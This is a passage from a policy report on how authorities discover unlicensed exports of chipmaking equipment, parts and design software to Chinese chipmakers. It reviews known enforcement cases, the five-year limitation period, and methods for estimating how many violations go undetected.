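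Foreign governments can also supply leads. After the leaders of the United States, Japan and South Korea met at Camp David in 2023, the Justice and Commerce departments began setting up a Disruptive Technology Protection Network with the other two countries to exchange information and enforcement methods. At a meeting in Washington, a Strike Force leader told Korean and Japanese officials that the Americans looked forward to "learning from" them, according to remarks published by the Department of Justice. No toolmaker case is publicly known to have begun this way.

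### A Dutch sanctions case

In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced German Aksenov, a Russian engineer who had worked for the toolmaker ASML and the chipmaker NXP, to three years in prison. He had broken European sanctions by sharing technical information about chipmaking with a contact in Russia. He had also copied files from his employers, but he was convicted mainly for the help he gave Russia.

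The case shows how theft and export offences can overlap. An engineer who takes a manual from ASML and gives it to a rival in the Netherlands may have stolen a trade secret but has exported nothing. If he gives the manual to someone in Russia, he may also break sanctions, even if ASML never complains. If ASML itself sent the manual to Russia without permission, that could be an export offence but not theft.

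Dutch intelligence was probably involved early. Before the trial, the government banned Aksenov from the country for 20 years on national security grounds, and such a ban would normally rest on information from the intelligence service. The service may still have joined an existing inquiry rather than supplied the first lead.

ASML itself reported a similar incident in its annual report for 2022, saying that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. The company said that export rules might have been broken as a result and that it had informed the authorities. Because ASML was the victim, it had far less to fear from disclosure than a company that had made an unlawful sale.

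### TSMC's complaint about its secrets

Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people in August 2025 with taking secrets about TSMC's most advanced manufacturing process. One of them had left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, the Japanese toolmaker. Prosecutors alleged that he persuaded two TSMC employees to give him information that would help Tokyo Electron improve its etching machines and win more of TSMC's business. In December they charged the subsidiary as well, accusing it of failing to prevent the theft.

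TSMC discovered the suspected leak through its own monitoring and reported it to the authorities. Companies can record who opens sensitive files and have strong reason to act when the wrong person does, so prosecutors can readily learn of stolen secrets from an employer's complaint. They are much less likely to learn of unlicensed exports this way, because the employer is usually the one that made the sale.

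The charges were about a Japanese supplier allegedly gaining an advantage with a Taiwanese customer, and did not involve shipping a machine to China. Counting the case as an export violation because it involves a toolmaker and a national security law would make foreign governments seem much more successful at finding unlicensed sales than they are.

### A Japanese prosecution that collapsed

Japan's best-known recent prosecution over an unlicensed export involved spray dryers, which turn liquids into powder, rather than chipmaking tools. In March 2020, Tokyo police arrested the president of the manufacturer, Ohkawara Kakohki, and two colleagues over sales to China and South Korea without licences. Police argued that the dryers needed licences because someone could use them to produce biological weapons.

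No complaint from a customer or employee seems to have led to the arrests. The police based the case on their own reading of a technical rule, and trade ministry officials had doubts about that reading. Prosecutors dropped the charges in July 2021, shortly before the trial was due to start. By then one of the three men had died of cancer after judges repeatedly refused him bail. In May 2025 the Tokyo High Court ruled that the arrests and prosecution had been unlawful.

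Applied Materials wrongly decided that its South Korean machines needed no licence, but Ohkawara Kakohki had a good case when it made a similar judgement about its dryers. An arrest or a subpoena shows that investigators think a sale was unlawful, but they may be mistaken on a technical question. Counting every arrest or subpoena as a violation could therefore overstate the total.

### False buyers and honest mistakes

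A company can report only the violations it knows about. If a Nanjing broker orders gauges from the Ohio firm and signs a false statement that they are for its own workshop, the firm's papers will look in order, and its internal auditors will see only a sale of EAR99 goods to an unlisted customer. The firm could review five years of exports, as BIS recommends, and still find nothing to disclose.

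Criminal investigators can investigate the same sale from the buyer's side. In one Strike Force case, prosecutors allege that Postovoy, a Russian citizen living in the United States, used his own American and Hong Kong companies to buy drone electronics from several unsuspecting suppliers. He allegedly routed the goods and payments through different countries to hide the Russian customers. No single supplier could see the whole scheme, but agents with access to bank records and several companies' orders could reconstruct it.

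Investigators can also uncover deception that an ordinary inspection would miss. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants used false documents and set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors, according to MCAC's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a repost of the Justice Department's announcement. The defendants have not been convicted, but if the allegation is true, an inspector could have counted the machines and reported none missing.

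Threatening a broker with prison may also lead to other cases, because a broker who pleads guilty can describe other orders and name other customers in the hope of a shorter sentence. Nothing in Chen's published plea shows that this happened, but JHI's other purchases would have been an obvious thing for agents to ask about.

Criminal investigators are much worse at finding honest mistakes. At GlobalFoundries and Exyte, nobody lied about the buyer or hid a payment, so little would have attracted an agent's attention. Agents who did come across the shipments would have struggled to prove that anyone acted wilfully. The companies found these violations because they could compare their own records with the rules.

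Some sales are hard to catch through either self-reporting or investigations that look for brokers and false buyers. A toolmaker that knowingly breaks the rules is unlikely to report itself, and if it deals directly with the buyer, there may be no broker to arrest. Applied Materials thought its sales were lawful, so it saw nothing to report. Its South Korean paperwork named SMIC, so agents looking for a false buyer would not have found one.

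## Which routes produced the known cases?

US authorities have resolved five known cases against toolmakers, other suppliers to chip factories and design-software vendors over unlicensed sales to China. It is established how only one of them came to light, the case against Exyte, which reported itself. No official has explained what first alerted the government to the other four, which account for more than 98 per cent of the value. Any ranking of the routes therefore depends mostly on assumptions about those four.

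### The coding rule and the five cases

A route of discovery counts as established only if an official document or a company's own filing identifies it. Every other case is labelled "government inquiry, trigger unpublished". A subpoena does not establish a route, because the agency already had some reason to send it. Neither does a spokesman's remark to a newspaper or a law firm's inference from the size of a penalty.

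The table includes only cases that ended in a US penalty or conviction since January 2019. In each case, the defendant is a company that supplies machines, parts, consumables, plant or design tools for making chips, and the buyer is in China.

| Company | Item | Value | Years of conduct | Route | Strength of evidence | Year resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | Ion implanters | $126.3 million | 2020–2022 | Government inquiry, trigger unpublished | Good for the inquiry, none for the trigger | 2026 |
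| Cadence | Design software, hardware and chip designs | $45.3 million | 2015–2021 | Government inquiry, trigger unpublished | Good for the inquiry, none for the trigger | 2025 |
| Exyte | Flowmeters, pressure transmitters and similar parts | $2.9 million | 2021–2022 | Company's own report | Strong, because the settlement agreement records it | 2026 |
| Solventum | Gas-filtration parts | About $1 million | 2021–2024 | Government inquiry, trigger unpublished | Weak, because the company may have come forward first | 2026 |
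| Coastal PVA | Wafer-cleaning brushes | $0.4 million | 2021–2024 | Government inquiry, trigger unpublished | Good for the inquiry, none for the trigger | 2026 |

The values come from BIS papers, except for Solventum's, which is a rough figure from Hoodline. Solventum's case also fits its label least well, because the company's spokesman did not make clear whether the company or BIS made contact first.

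The rule excludes some suggestive evidence. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credits its Boston field office and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) with the Applied Materials investigation, so the first lead may have been a customs record. But BIS does not say which agency opened the case, and HSI could equally have joined later.

In practice, self-disclosure is almost the only route that can pass this test, because it is the only one BIS regularly has a reason to record, as it did in the opening lines of Exyte's settlement agreement. Counting only the cases with an established route would be badly misleading, because self-disclosure would account for all of them.

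### Whether other cases are missing

BIS's annual report lists all 53 administrative enforcement actions it completed in fiscal 2025. Most have nothing to do with chips. Twenty-nine are export bans on people with criminal convictions, many of them for smuggling guns or ammunition, and 13 are temporary bans, mainly on Russian airlines. The other 11 are settlements with companies, and only Cadence's meets the criteria for the table.

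Some other settlements come close to qualifying for inclusion. Indium Corporation sold solder, a material used to connect chips, but sold it to Russia. Haas Automation's machine parts went to listed buyers in both Russia and China, but Haas makes general metalworking machines. The parts were worth only $29,254, so including the case would barely change the totals by value.

Kharon's overview of enforcement against chip exports to China, published in May, names the same four companies for 2026 as the table. The largest chip-related settlement since then is Bosch's. Another settlement, reached in early 2026 with the camera maker Teledyne FLIR, partly concerned thermal cameras sent to a restricted address, according to Edwards (2026), in *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*. Neither settlement qualifies for the table.

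A small case from 2019 to 2024 could still be missing. BIS's press releases are not a reliable check, because its news page omits the Exyte, Solventum and Coastal PVA cases. One missing case would hardly affect each route's share by value, but it could noticeably change the shares by number of cases. If the missing company had reported itself, the share of self-disclosed cases would rise from one in five to one in three.

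The BIS report also includes the conviction of Lin Chen, who helped a listed Chinese chipmaker buy an American wafer-cutting machine. Chen received four months in prison and a $5,000 fine in early 2025. The table omits the case because Chen acted for the buyer and prosecutors did not accuse the toolmaker of anything. What prompted the case is also unpublished.

### Chip companies for comparison

Three other companies sold chips, wafers or sensors rather than the means of making them. GlobalFoundries and Bosch reported their own violations. The third, Alpha and Omega Semiconductor, designs chips that regulate electrical power. In June 2025 it agreed to pay $4.25 million for sending Huawei about 1,650 power chips and demonstration boards, all classified as EAR99, without a licence.

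Alpha and Omega told investors in early 2020 that the Justice Department was investigating its business with Huawei. Prosecutors closed their investigation in January 2024 without bringing charges, but BIS later charged the company with 15 violations, 11 of them for acting with knowledge that a violation would occur. Neither the company's filings nor BIS's annual report includes the reason the investigation began, so this report classifies the trigger as unpublished.

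The size of the penalty suggests that Alpha and Omega did not report its own violations. The annual report does not value the goods, but 1,650 such items would normally be worth thousands of dollars, not millions. The maximum penalty would then be a fixed sum per violation rather than one based on the value of the goods. From January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set that sum at $374,474, or about $5.6 million for all 15 violations. Under BIS's guidelines, the base penalty for a disclosed violation cannot exceed half the maximum even in an egregious case, which would be $2.8 million here. BIS can adjust a base penalty upwards, however, so the company may still have disclosed the violations.

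Synopsys is the only design-software vendor known to have received a BIS subpoena in an inquiry with no published outcome. If that inquiry ended in a penalty, it would get the same label as Cadence's.

### Counting by number and by value

One of the five cases, Exyte's, came to light through self-disclosure. It accounted for only $2.85 million of the roughly $175.8 million in sales, or 1.6 per cent, and 13 of the 150 violations that BIS charged, or 9 per cent. Applied Materials accounted for 72 per cent of the sales by value and Cadence for another 26 per cent.

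None of these measures is clearly best. Counting cases gives Coastal's brushes the same weight as Applied Materials' implanters, although the implanters probably helped SMIC far more. Two companies dominate a count by value, which may also understate self-disclosure because companies that report themselves early have less time to build up unlawful sales. The number of charges depends on how BIS divides up the conduct. For example, it charged Solventum with only two violations for 96 parts.

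Changing the assumptions moves the two main measures by very different amounts:

| Route | Assumption | Share of cases | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-disclosure | The coding rule as stated | 20% | 1.6% |
| Self-disclosure | Solventum also reported itself first | 40% | 2.2% |
| Self-disclosure | The three comparison companies are included | 38% | 35% |
| Tips | All four unexplained cases began with a tip | 80% | 98% |
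| Tips | Only Applied Materials' case did | 20% | 72% |
| Tips | Only Solventum's and Coastal's cases did | 40% | 0.8% |

The third row counts Alpha and Omega in the number of cases but not in the value. Most of the increase in value comes from Bosch, whose sales of $72.4 million were larger than Cadence's. Adding Bosch alone to the five cases would raise self-disclosure's share of the value from 1.6 per cent to about 30 per cent.

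The 98 per cent in the fourth row follows entirely from the assumption that every unexplained inquiry began with a tip. This is the most favourable reading for whistleblowers. If it were correct, employees and business partners would have exposed nearly all the unlawful sales by value, and the case for paying them would look very strong. But replacing "tip" with "licence file" or "intelligence report" would give the same figure.

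The four cases probably did not all begin the same way. The Applied Materials case could plausibly have begun with the licence applications, and the Coastal case with the company's direct shipments to SMIC.

The last two rows show that if BIS published what triggered the Applied Materials case, we would know how the government discovered 72 per cent of the value. The triggers for Solventum and Coastal together would account for less than 1 per cent.

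### How long the cases took

The first known government action gives only the latest date by which the authorities could have discovered a violation.

| Company | First violation charged | First known government action | Years to that action | Resolved | Years to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | September 2015 | February 2021 | 5.4 | July 2025 | 9.8 |
| Applied Materials | November 2020 | August 2022 | 1.8 | February 2026 | 5.3 |
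| Solventum | January 2021 | Unpublished | Unknown | April 2026 | 5.3 |
| Exyte | March 2021 | Unpublished | Unknown | January 2026 | 4.8 |
| Coastal PVA | May 2021 | Probably around mid-2024 | About 3 | Spring 2026 | About 4.9 |

The median time from first violation to resolution is 5.3 years. In the Applied Materials case, most of the time passed after detection. Prosecutors sent their subpoena within two years of the first attempted shipment, and the government then took another three and a half years to reach a settlement. Cadence's violations went on for much longer before anyone is known to have acted, but its case also took more than four years to resolve after the first subpoena.

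Coastal's date is an estimate. The company stopped selling to SMIC only after it learned it needed a licence, and its last sale was on 19 May 2024. It had averaged one sale every two months, so it probably learned of the requirement within a few months of that date.

Self-disclosure does not necessarily bring violations to light quickly. GlobalFoundries sent BIS its first submission about 2.2 years after its first unlawful shipment, and prosecutors took slightly less time to reach Applied Materials. The GlobalFoundries case then moved much faster, ending 1.6 years after that submission. Alpha and Omega's case surfaced sooner but took longer to resolve. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, so the company's first violation came at most about nine months before it told investors about the investigation. The penalty came more than five years later.

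These delays may be shorter than those for violations in general, because a sale that stays hidden long enough usually becomes too old to penalise.

### The five-year limit

BIS generally has five years from a violation to bring a civil case, and prosecutors have the same period to bring criminal charges. In April 2024 Congress extended the period to ten years for violations of the emergency powers law that underlies most US sanctions, but not for violations of the Export Control Reform Act, under which BIS enforces the EAR. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) mentions no change to the limit since then.

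Each violation has its own deadline for bringing a case. If the Ohio firm knowingly sent gauges to the listed chipmaker on 1 March 2021 and again on 1 March 2023, BIS would have until 1 March 2026 for the first shipment and until 1 March 2028 for the second. If BIS discovered both in 2027, it could penalise only the second, unless the firm agreed to waive the deadline for the first.

Cadence's agreement to pause the deadline for bringing charges helps explain how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could charge it over conduct from almost ten years earlier. BIS dates the first charged transaction to around 30 September 2015, so the normal deadline had already passed when it sent its subpoena in February 2021. For at least that transaction, Cadence must have waived or not raised the defence that the deadline had passed. If Cadence had refused, BIS could still have charged most of the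 sales, because the charges over hardware and software sales begin in December 2016.

Applied Materials and Solventum also settled after the normal five-year deadline for their earliest charge. The other 55 charges against Applied Materials and the other, larger charge against Solventum were still within the deadline.

### Why four settlements came in early 2026

No case that meets the criteria seems to have been resolved between January 2019 and June 2025. Cadence settled in July 2025, and the other four cases were resolved in roughly the first four months of 2026. Kharon calls this an "enforcement surge". In its annual report, BIS attributes its stronger record to the Trump administration's focus on enforcement.

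The five-year limit is another possible explanation. BIS put SMIC and several related companies on the Entity List in December 2020, and suppliers began breaking the new restrictions within months. The deadlines for those first violations therefore fall between late 2025 and mid-2026. BIS announced its settlement with Exyte on 7 January 2026, according to Edwards, two months before the fifth anniversary of Exyte's first unlawful delivery. It settled with Applied Materials 40 days before the fifth anniversary of that company's first completed shipment from South Korea, and with Coastal one or two months before the fifth anniversary of Coastal's first sale.

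Three such near misses suggest that BIS was working to a deadline. But the violations began at about the same time, so investigations of similar length could have produced the same pattern without a deadline. The deadline was also not absolute, since Bosch settled almost six years after its first unlawful sale. The administration's priorities may have affected the size of the penalties, even if they did not determine when the cases ended.

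Later events fit the deadline theory slightly better. Miller & Chevalier thought it "highly likely" that BIS would announce multiple enforcement actions in the second half of 2026, partly because the agency had more money and staff. BIS's news page lists none between the Bosch settlement in June and mid-November. This is weak evidence, because the page omitted three of the four settlements from early 2026.

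If the theory is right, the wave of settlements is due more to when BIS listed SMIC than to any recent improvement in how it discovers violations. None of the five cases involves the broader controls on advanced chipmaking tools that BIS introduced in October 2022. The five-year deadline for the earliest violations of those controls falls in October 2027, so the first settlements over them may not appear until around then.

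## How much could be going undetected?

The five known cases are a biased sample of unlawful sales to Chinese chipmakers, because each way of discovering a violation works better on some sellers than on others. Multiplying them by some factor would not give a sound estimate of the total. Studies of corporate fraud and cartels suggest that undetected offences can outnumber detected ones, but the detection rates in those studies do not transfer well to export controls. It is easier to work out which kinds of sale are likely to stay hidden than to estimate how many do.

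### Who gets caught

Applied Materials and Cadence were good targets for an investigator. Both are large listed companies that keep years of emails, employ compliance staff and need US permission for some of their trade. A subpoena to such a company can produce a detailed history of a sale. A two-person trading firm in Hong Kong may have few records and no reason to hand them over.

Suppose there are 100 unlawful sales, 40 by large companies and 60 by small resellers. If the authorities discover half of the sales by large companies and one in twenty of those by resellers, they will find 20 and 3 respectively. Large companies would then account for 87 per cent of the known cases but only 40 per cent of the violations. These numbers are invented, but any difference in detection rates skews the known cases toward the group that is caught more often.

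Used machines are probably the largest blind spot. If an unlisted factory in Wuxi closes and sells an American etching machine to a listed chipmaker, the sale is an in-country transfer and needs a US licence. The toolmaker may never hear of it, customs officers don't record it, and the seller may be a bank unfamiliar with the EAR. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) quotes sources who say banks regularly auction old chipmaking equipment, and auctions in China sold older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025. None of the five known cases involves a used machine.

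Parts are easier to miss than machines because factories buy them constantly, in small amounts and from many suppliers. Such sales sometimes come to light, as with Exyte and Coastal PVA. But an agent with two dozen open cases has little reason to investigate a $20,000 order of brushes instead of a $4 million implanter.

For software, the public knows only about the aliases that failed. Many Cadence employees knew who their disguised customer was. A more careful buyer would order through a genuine design firm, pay from that firm's account and run the software on a rented server in another country, so the vendor's staff might suspect nothing.

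Violations by companies that misread the law, as Applied Materials, Exyte and Bosch did, are also easy to miss, because the companies themselves believe they are complying.

Not every violation missing from the public record is undetected, however, because BIS deals with some in unpublished warning letters.

### Estimating a total from the overlap between two sources

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake, also works with two lists of offences. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second sample. If a quarter of the second sample is marked, the marked fish probably make up about a quarter of the lake's population.

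Suppose tips lead BIS to 12 unlawful sales in a year, a search of export declarations leads it to 10, and 4 sales are on both lists. The search found 4 of the 12 sales that the tips revealed, or one in three. If it was equally likely to find any other unlawful sale, its 10 sales are about a third of the total, so the total is about 30. BIS would know of 18 different sales, and about 12 would be undetected. In general, if two independent sources find *n1* and *n2* cases with *m* in common, the total is about *n1 × n2 / m*.

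With lists this short, the estimate depends heavily on the overlap:

| Sales on both lists | Estimated total | Known | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 120 | 21 | 99 |
| 0 | No upper limit | 22 | Unknown |

With no overlap, the formula divides by zero. A common correction adds one to each count before multiplying and dividing, then subtracts one from the result, which would give a total of 142 here. The true total could be higher, because two random lists of 10 and 12 would be even less likely to overlap if the total were 1,000.

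The known chip cases have the same problem. Exyte reported itself, and the government apparently reached the other four companies first. If there were *N* violators in all and those four were a random selection, the chance that Exyte was not among them would be *(N − 4) / N*. That is 20 per cent if there are only five violators, 92 per cent if there are 50, and 99.9 per cent if there are 5,000. Exyte's absence from the four would be mildly surprising if the five known violators were the only ones, but it is almost as likely with 50 violators as with 5,000, so we can't use it to tell which number is closer to the truth.

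The lack of overlap may also result from how BIS keeps its records. Once a company discloses a violation, it is no longer there to be discovered, unlike a marked fish that an ecologist puts back. BIS gives a company credit for disclosing only if it came forward early enough, and the published papers don't mention any tip that arrived later. Outsiders could therefore see no overlap even if BIS's files contained a lot of it.

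### Why disclosures and tips are not independent

Capture-recapture also assumes that appearing on one list doesn't change a case's chance of appearing on the other. Disclosures and tips break this assumption in several ways.

In the earlier example of 100 unlawful sales, suppose that disclosures reveal 20 of the 40 sales by large companies, that tips independently reveal 20 of the same 40, and that neither reveals any of the 60 sales by resellers. About 10 sales will be on both lists, so the formula gives 20 × 20 / 10, or 40, which is correct for large companies but omits all 60 sales by resellers.

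An employee's internal complaint can lead to both a disclosure and a tip. If this raised the overlap to 16, the estimate would fall to 25. But employees may see no point in contacting BIS once their company has done so. If that cut the overlap to 2, the estimate would rise to 200. The formula could give 25, 40 or 200, depending on how people behave, when the true total is 100.

BIS could improve on this by recording every independent source for each case, including those that arrive after it opens a file. It could then compare sources that are less closely connected, such as export declarations and tips. The estimate would still leave out any reseller whose deals never appear in either source.

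### What cartel researchers have found

Economists have applied capture-recapture to cartels, in which competitors secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. In *A tip of the iceberg?*, Ormosi (2011) treated each year of European Commission enforcement as a new sample instead of comparing two sources. He then looked for companies caught more than once. Between 1984 and 2005, the Commission detected 110 cartels involving 492 companies, 94 of which were repeat offenders.

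Some companies give up collusion, go out of business or learn to avoid detection, so the model estimates two probabilities. The first is that a company remains catchable from one year to the next, and the second is that the Commission catches a still-catchable company in a given year. The second probability was below 20 per cent in all but three years and often below 10 per cent. Ormosi regards these figures as an upper bound, because companies that are never caught are probably harder to catch. The journal version, *A Tip of the Iceberg?* (Ormosi, 2014), also puts the rate below a fifth.

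These estimates are annual, so they don't mean that four cartels in five are never discovered. A violation with a 15 per cent chance of discovery each year has a 56 per cent chance over five years, and one with a 10 per cent chance has a 41 per cent chance. The five-year chance matters for export violations because they generally become too old to penalise after that time.

This version of the method needs repeat offenders, and none of the five chip suppliers appears twice among the known cases. An older method, which Ormosi also describes, estimates the annual detection rate from how long detected cartels had lasted. If most were short-lived, the authorities are probably catching them quickly. This method gave a rate of no more than 13–17 per cent for American cartels between 1961 and 1988, and about 13 per cent for European ones in a later study.

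The conduct in the five chip cases lasted about three years on average, which would imply a detection rate of roughly a third each year if detection had ended all of it. But Cadence dropped its main unlawful customer after its own review, months before BIS's subpoena. The calculation also omits undetected violators, such as a reseller that made one unlawful sale and then stopped.

Davies and Ormosi estimate that competition authorities detect at most a sixth of the total potential harm from cartels. That total includes harm that enforcement deters, so the fraction is not a detection rate. They also estimate that undetected harm is at least twice detected harm, which would mean that authorities detect at most a third of the harm that actually occurs.

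### What researchers have found about corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied all reported frauds in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators did more to expose them than investors, auditors and securities regulators, the groups one might expect to do it. People were more likely to blow the whistle if they had access to information or stood to earn a reward.

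The three economists later used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. After Enron's fraud came to light in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look hard for problems. Journalists and investors were also suspicious of these companies.

The economists assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and found no sign otherwise in earlier data. They also assumed that the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud at those clients. If investigators expose fraud at 9 per cent of closely examined companies and 3 per cent of the rest, they normally catch about one fraud in three.

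The comparison covered 353 former Andersen clients and about 2,400 other companies. The best estimate was that a third of fraud is detected, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 45 per cent. If the new auditors missed some fraud, the true detection rate is lower. The estimate implies that about 10 per cent of large US public companies were committing securities fraud in an average year.

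### Do these rates apply to export violations?

If the five known cases were a third of the total, there would be 15 violators, or between 11 and 21 using the confidence interval from the study of accounting fraud. That range is far too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty about whether exporters resemble the companies in the study.

The detection rate is probably lower for export violations than for fraud. The main fraud estimate covers only companies with more than $750 million in assets, which excludes a small brush maker like Coastal. For securities fraud broadly defined, the estimated detection rate was 47 per cent at large companies and 29 per cent at smaller ones. New auditors are also less likely to discover an unlicensed sale than false accounts, because the revenue is real and the customer has paid.

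Fraud and cartels also have victims with a reason to complain, since investors lose money and customers pay inflated prices. In an unlicensed sale, the buyer and seller both get what they want, so neither has a reason to complain. Cartel members can also betray each other, and the first to confess may escape a fine. A toolmaker selling directly to a chipmaker usually has no accomplice with that incentive.

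However, BIS has some advantages over fraud investigators. It has a list of forbidden buyers and a file of every licence application, and chipmaking machines are large, expensive and few. A competent search for unlicensed sales of new machines to SMIC could be much more effective than a general search for false accounting.

Another difference is that the fraud study counted alleged frauds and accounting corrections, while the five chip cases all ended in penalties. The study is good evidence that most violations can stay hidden even among large, closely watched companies, but it is a poor basis for choosing a number by which to multiply the five chip cases to estimate the true total.

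### An American tool in a restricted factory

The lawful supply of restricted equipment to Chinese factories is so large and poorly documented that outsiders cannot estimate the unlawful supply by counting the equipment in the factories and subtracting what arrived lawfully.

| How the item got there | Unlawful sale under US rules? | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Bought before the rules applied to the buyer | No | Delivery date |
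| Bought under a BIS licence | No | Licence file |
| Sold to an unlisted affiliate that kept it | Generally not | Location of the machine |
| Passed from that affiliate to a listed factory | Usually, if it is American | Serial numbers at both sites |
| Made abroad, outside the EAR | No | Where it and its parts were made |
| Made in China | Generally not | The machine itself |
| Software copied without the vendor's help | No sale by the vendor | Licence and usage logs |

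Several of these explanations apply to a single supplier, Applied Materials. After BIS listed SMIC, the company requested hundreds of licences to supply SMIC, sent it other items that Applied believed were outside the EAR, and kept selling to SMIC affiliates that were not listed, according to BIS. Even the unlawful implanters included parts added from Singapore that were foreign-made and needed no US licence.

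Until recently, Korean- and Taiwanese-owned factories in China could also receive American chipmaking equipment and consumables without individual licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* says the agency has ended that arrangement. Machines delivered under it can lawfully stay where they are. Moving one to a listed chipmaker would need a licence, but an outsider who saw the machine there could not tell when or how it had arrived.

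Chinese factories also use foreign machines lawfully, which makes it even harder to infer violations from the chips they produce. In 2022, SMIC sold chips made with an advanced 7-nanometre process without using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most advanced type, which ASML has never sold to China. SMIC used older immersion lithography machines and exposed the most critical layers several times.

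The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies bought close to 90 of the 129 immersion machines ASML shipped in 2024. The think tank calculates that those machines alone could process several million wafers of this class, far more than Huawei needed for the AI processors it reportedly shipped in 2025. It says the machines were exported legally and that Chinese companies stockpiled equipment before the Dutch government tightened its rules. An advanced Chinese chip is therefore weak evidence of an unlawful sale. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, also treats China's easy access to older lithography equipment as the real threat.

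A sale can look improper and still be lawful. When ASML faced criticism for supplying a Chinese company with military ties, the Dutch foreign ministry confirmed that the equipment was not subject to export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML under fire for selling DUV equipment to Chinese firm*.

Chinese substitutes will make undetected violations even harder to estimate. Reuters reports that China has begun producing its own immersion lithography machines, with reported plans for five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the 131 that ASML shipped in 2025. For now, Chinese machines account for little of the lithography equipment in the country's factories.

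### Evidence that is harder to explain

Some reports point to evasion. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*, citing the Financial Times, says that Chinese factories, including SMIC's, have been improving their immersion machines with grey-market components. Reuters reports that a secret project in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, partly with components salvaged from older ASML machines and bought second-hand. According to people familiar with the project, intermediaries sometimes hid who the final buyer was, and the prototype contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports.

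This is the best public evidence that restricted parts reach China through channels their makers don't control. But the sources are anonymous, and the reports don't identify the sellers, the dates of sale or the country whose rules applied. Selling a Japanese component might break Japanese law without breaking the EAR. The sellers may also be dealers who bought the parts lawfully, in which case an audit of ASML or Nikon would find nothing.

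In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that the US government believed an entire EUV machine might be operating in China, according to DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026). US officials published no evidence and declined Bloomberg's requests for it, citing its sensitivity.

Shah, Dey and Peverieri report in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* that ASML denied ever shipping an EUV machine, or any part specially designed for one, to China. The denial doesn't cover what a later owner might have done. However, the machines weigh about 180 tonnes and need constant servicing, and ASML argues that nobody could move or run one without its knowledge. That argument is persuasive for a complete machine but much less so for a crate of parts. Without evidence from the US government, the allegation should not count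 as a known or even probable violation.

Evidence about design software is even thinner. A purchase record doesn't show whether BIS had licensed the sale, and an engineer's CV that mentions an American program doesn't show whether the copy was authorised. An unauthorised copy may help a Chinese chip designer as much as a purchased one, but it involves no sale by the vendor.

Changes of ownership may also put some trade beyond the rules. The listed Chinese toolmaker SMEE sold two unlisted subsidiaries to a new company, AMIES, starting in December 2025, according to Kharon. The month before, BIS had suspended its rule extending a company's listing to its majority-owned affiliates. If the rule returns, SMEE's listing will not cover those two businesses through ownership. Such methods, which the House Select Committee on the CCP calls "entity obfuscation", can defeat the purpose of a control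 without an unlawful sale to detect.

### The case that large vendors mostly comply

There may be few known cases because there are few violations, at least among the handful of companies that make most of the world's chipmaking machines. These companies know which Chinese chipmakers BIS has listed, and their software can block orders under those names. Applied Materials earned about 90 per cent of its revenue abroad, so a ban on exporting would threaten the whole company, while each implanter sold to SMIC was worth a few million dollars.

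Applied Materials had also sought more than 1,100 BIS licences. A company planning to hide its trade with a customer doesn't usually send the government hundreds of applications about that customer. Large vendors also had less need to break the law because they had lawful ways to keep selling, including getting licences, selling to unlisted customers and supplying products made abroad.

New machines are hard to sell secretly because the vendor has to build, ship, install and maintain them, and dozens of people handle the records. A competitor may also notice the lost order.

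The Applied Materials investigation somewhat supports this view. The government examined the company for more than three years and had access to its internal documents. BIS charged a single scheme, based on a theory that the company had applied openly within its own compliance system. If unlawful sales were routine at large toolmakers, investigators would probably have found several unrelated schemes. However, settlements can leave out weaker allegations, and one company is a small sample.

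### The case that detection is weak

The same 1,100 applications can also support the opposite view. A company applies for a licence when it thinks it needs one, so its applications don't show sales that it wrongly considers exempt. Applied Materials was applying for licences to supply SMIC while unlawfully shipping it unlicensed implanters. It shipped 54 of them in just over 14 months, or nearly four a month. By comparison, SMIC bought an average of three Applied Materials tools of all kinds per month between 2016 and 2020.

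The small cases are more worrying. There is no reason to think Coastal was the only small supplier that didn't know it needed a licence. The list of restricted buyers also keeps growing, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says it added 142 parties across all industries in 2025. Each addition can suddenly make a small supplier's routine order a violation.

SMIC or one of its companies also appears in all five known cases. In Cadence's case, SMIC was one of the Entity List companies that downloaded software. Many other Chinese chip companies are on the list, so either suppliers have been much more careful with those companies or investigators have looked mainly at SMIC.

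Timing is an innocent explanation for part of this. BIS listed SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in 2020, but listed the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory only in December 2022. The known cases took about five years from first violation to settlement, so penalties over Yangtze Memory might not appear until 2027 or later.

Compliance plausibly explains the lack of cases in which large American vendors knowingly sold new machines to listed chipmakers, but it is a poor explanation for the lack of cases involving used machines, small resellers and parts traded inside China, because the authorities have few ways to learn of these sales and the sellers may not know the rules.

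### Observations that would tell them apart

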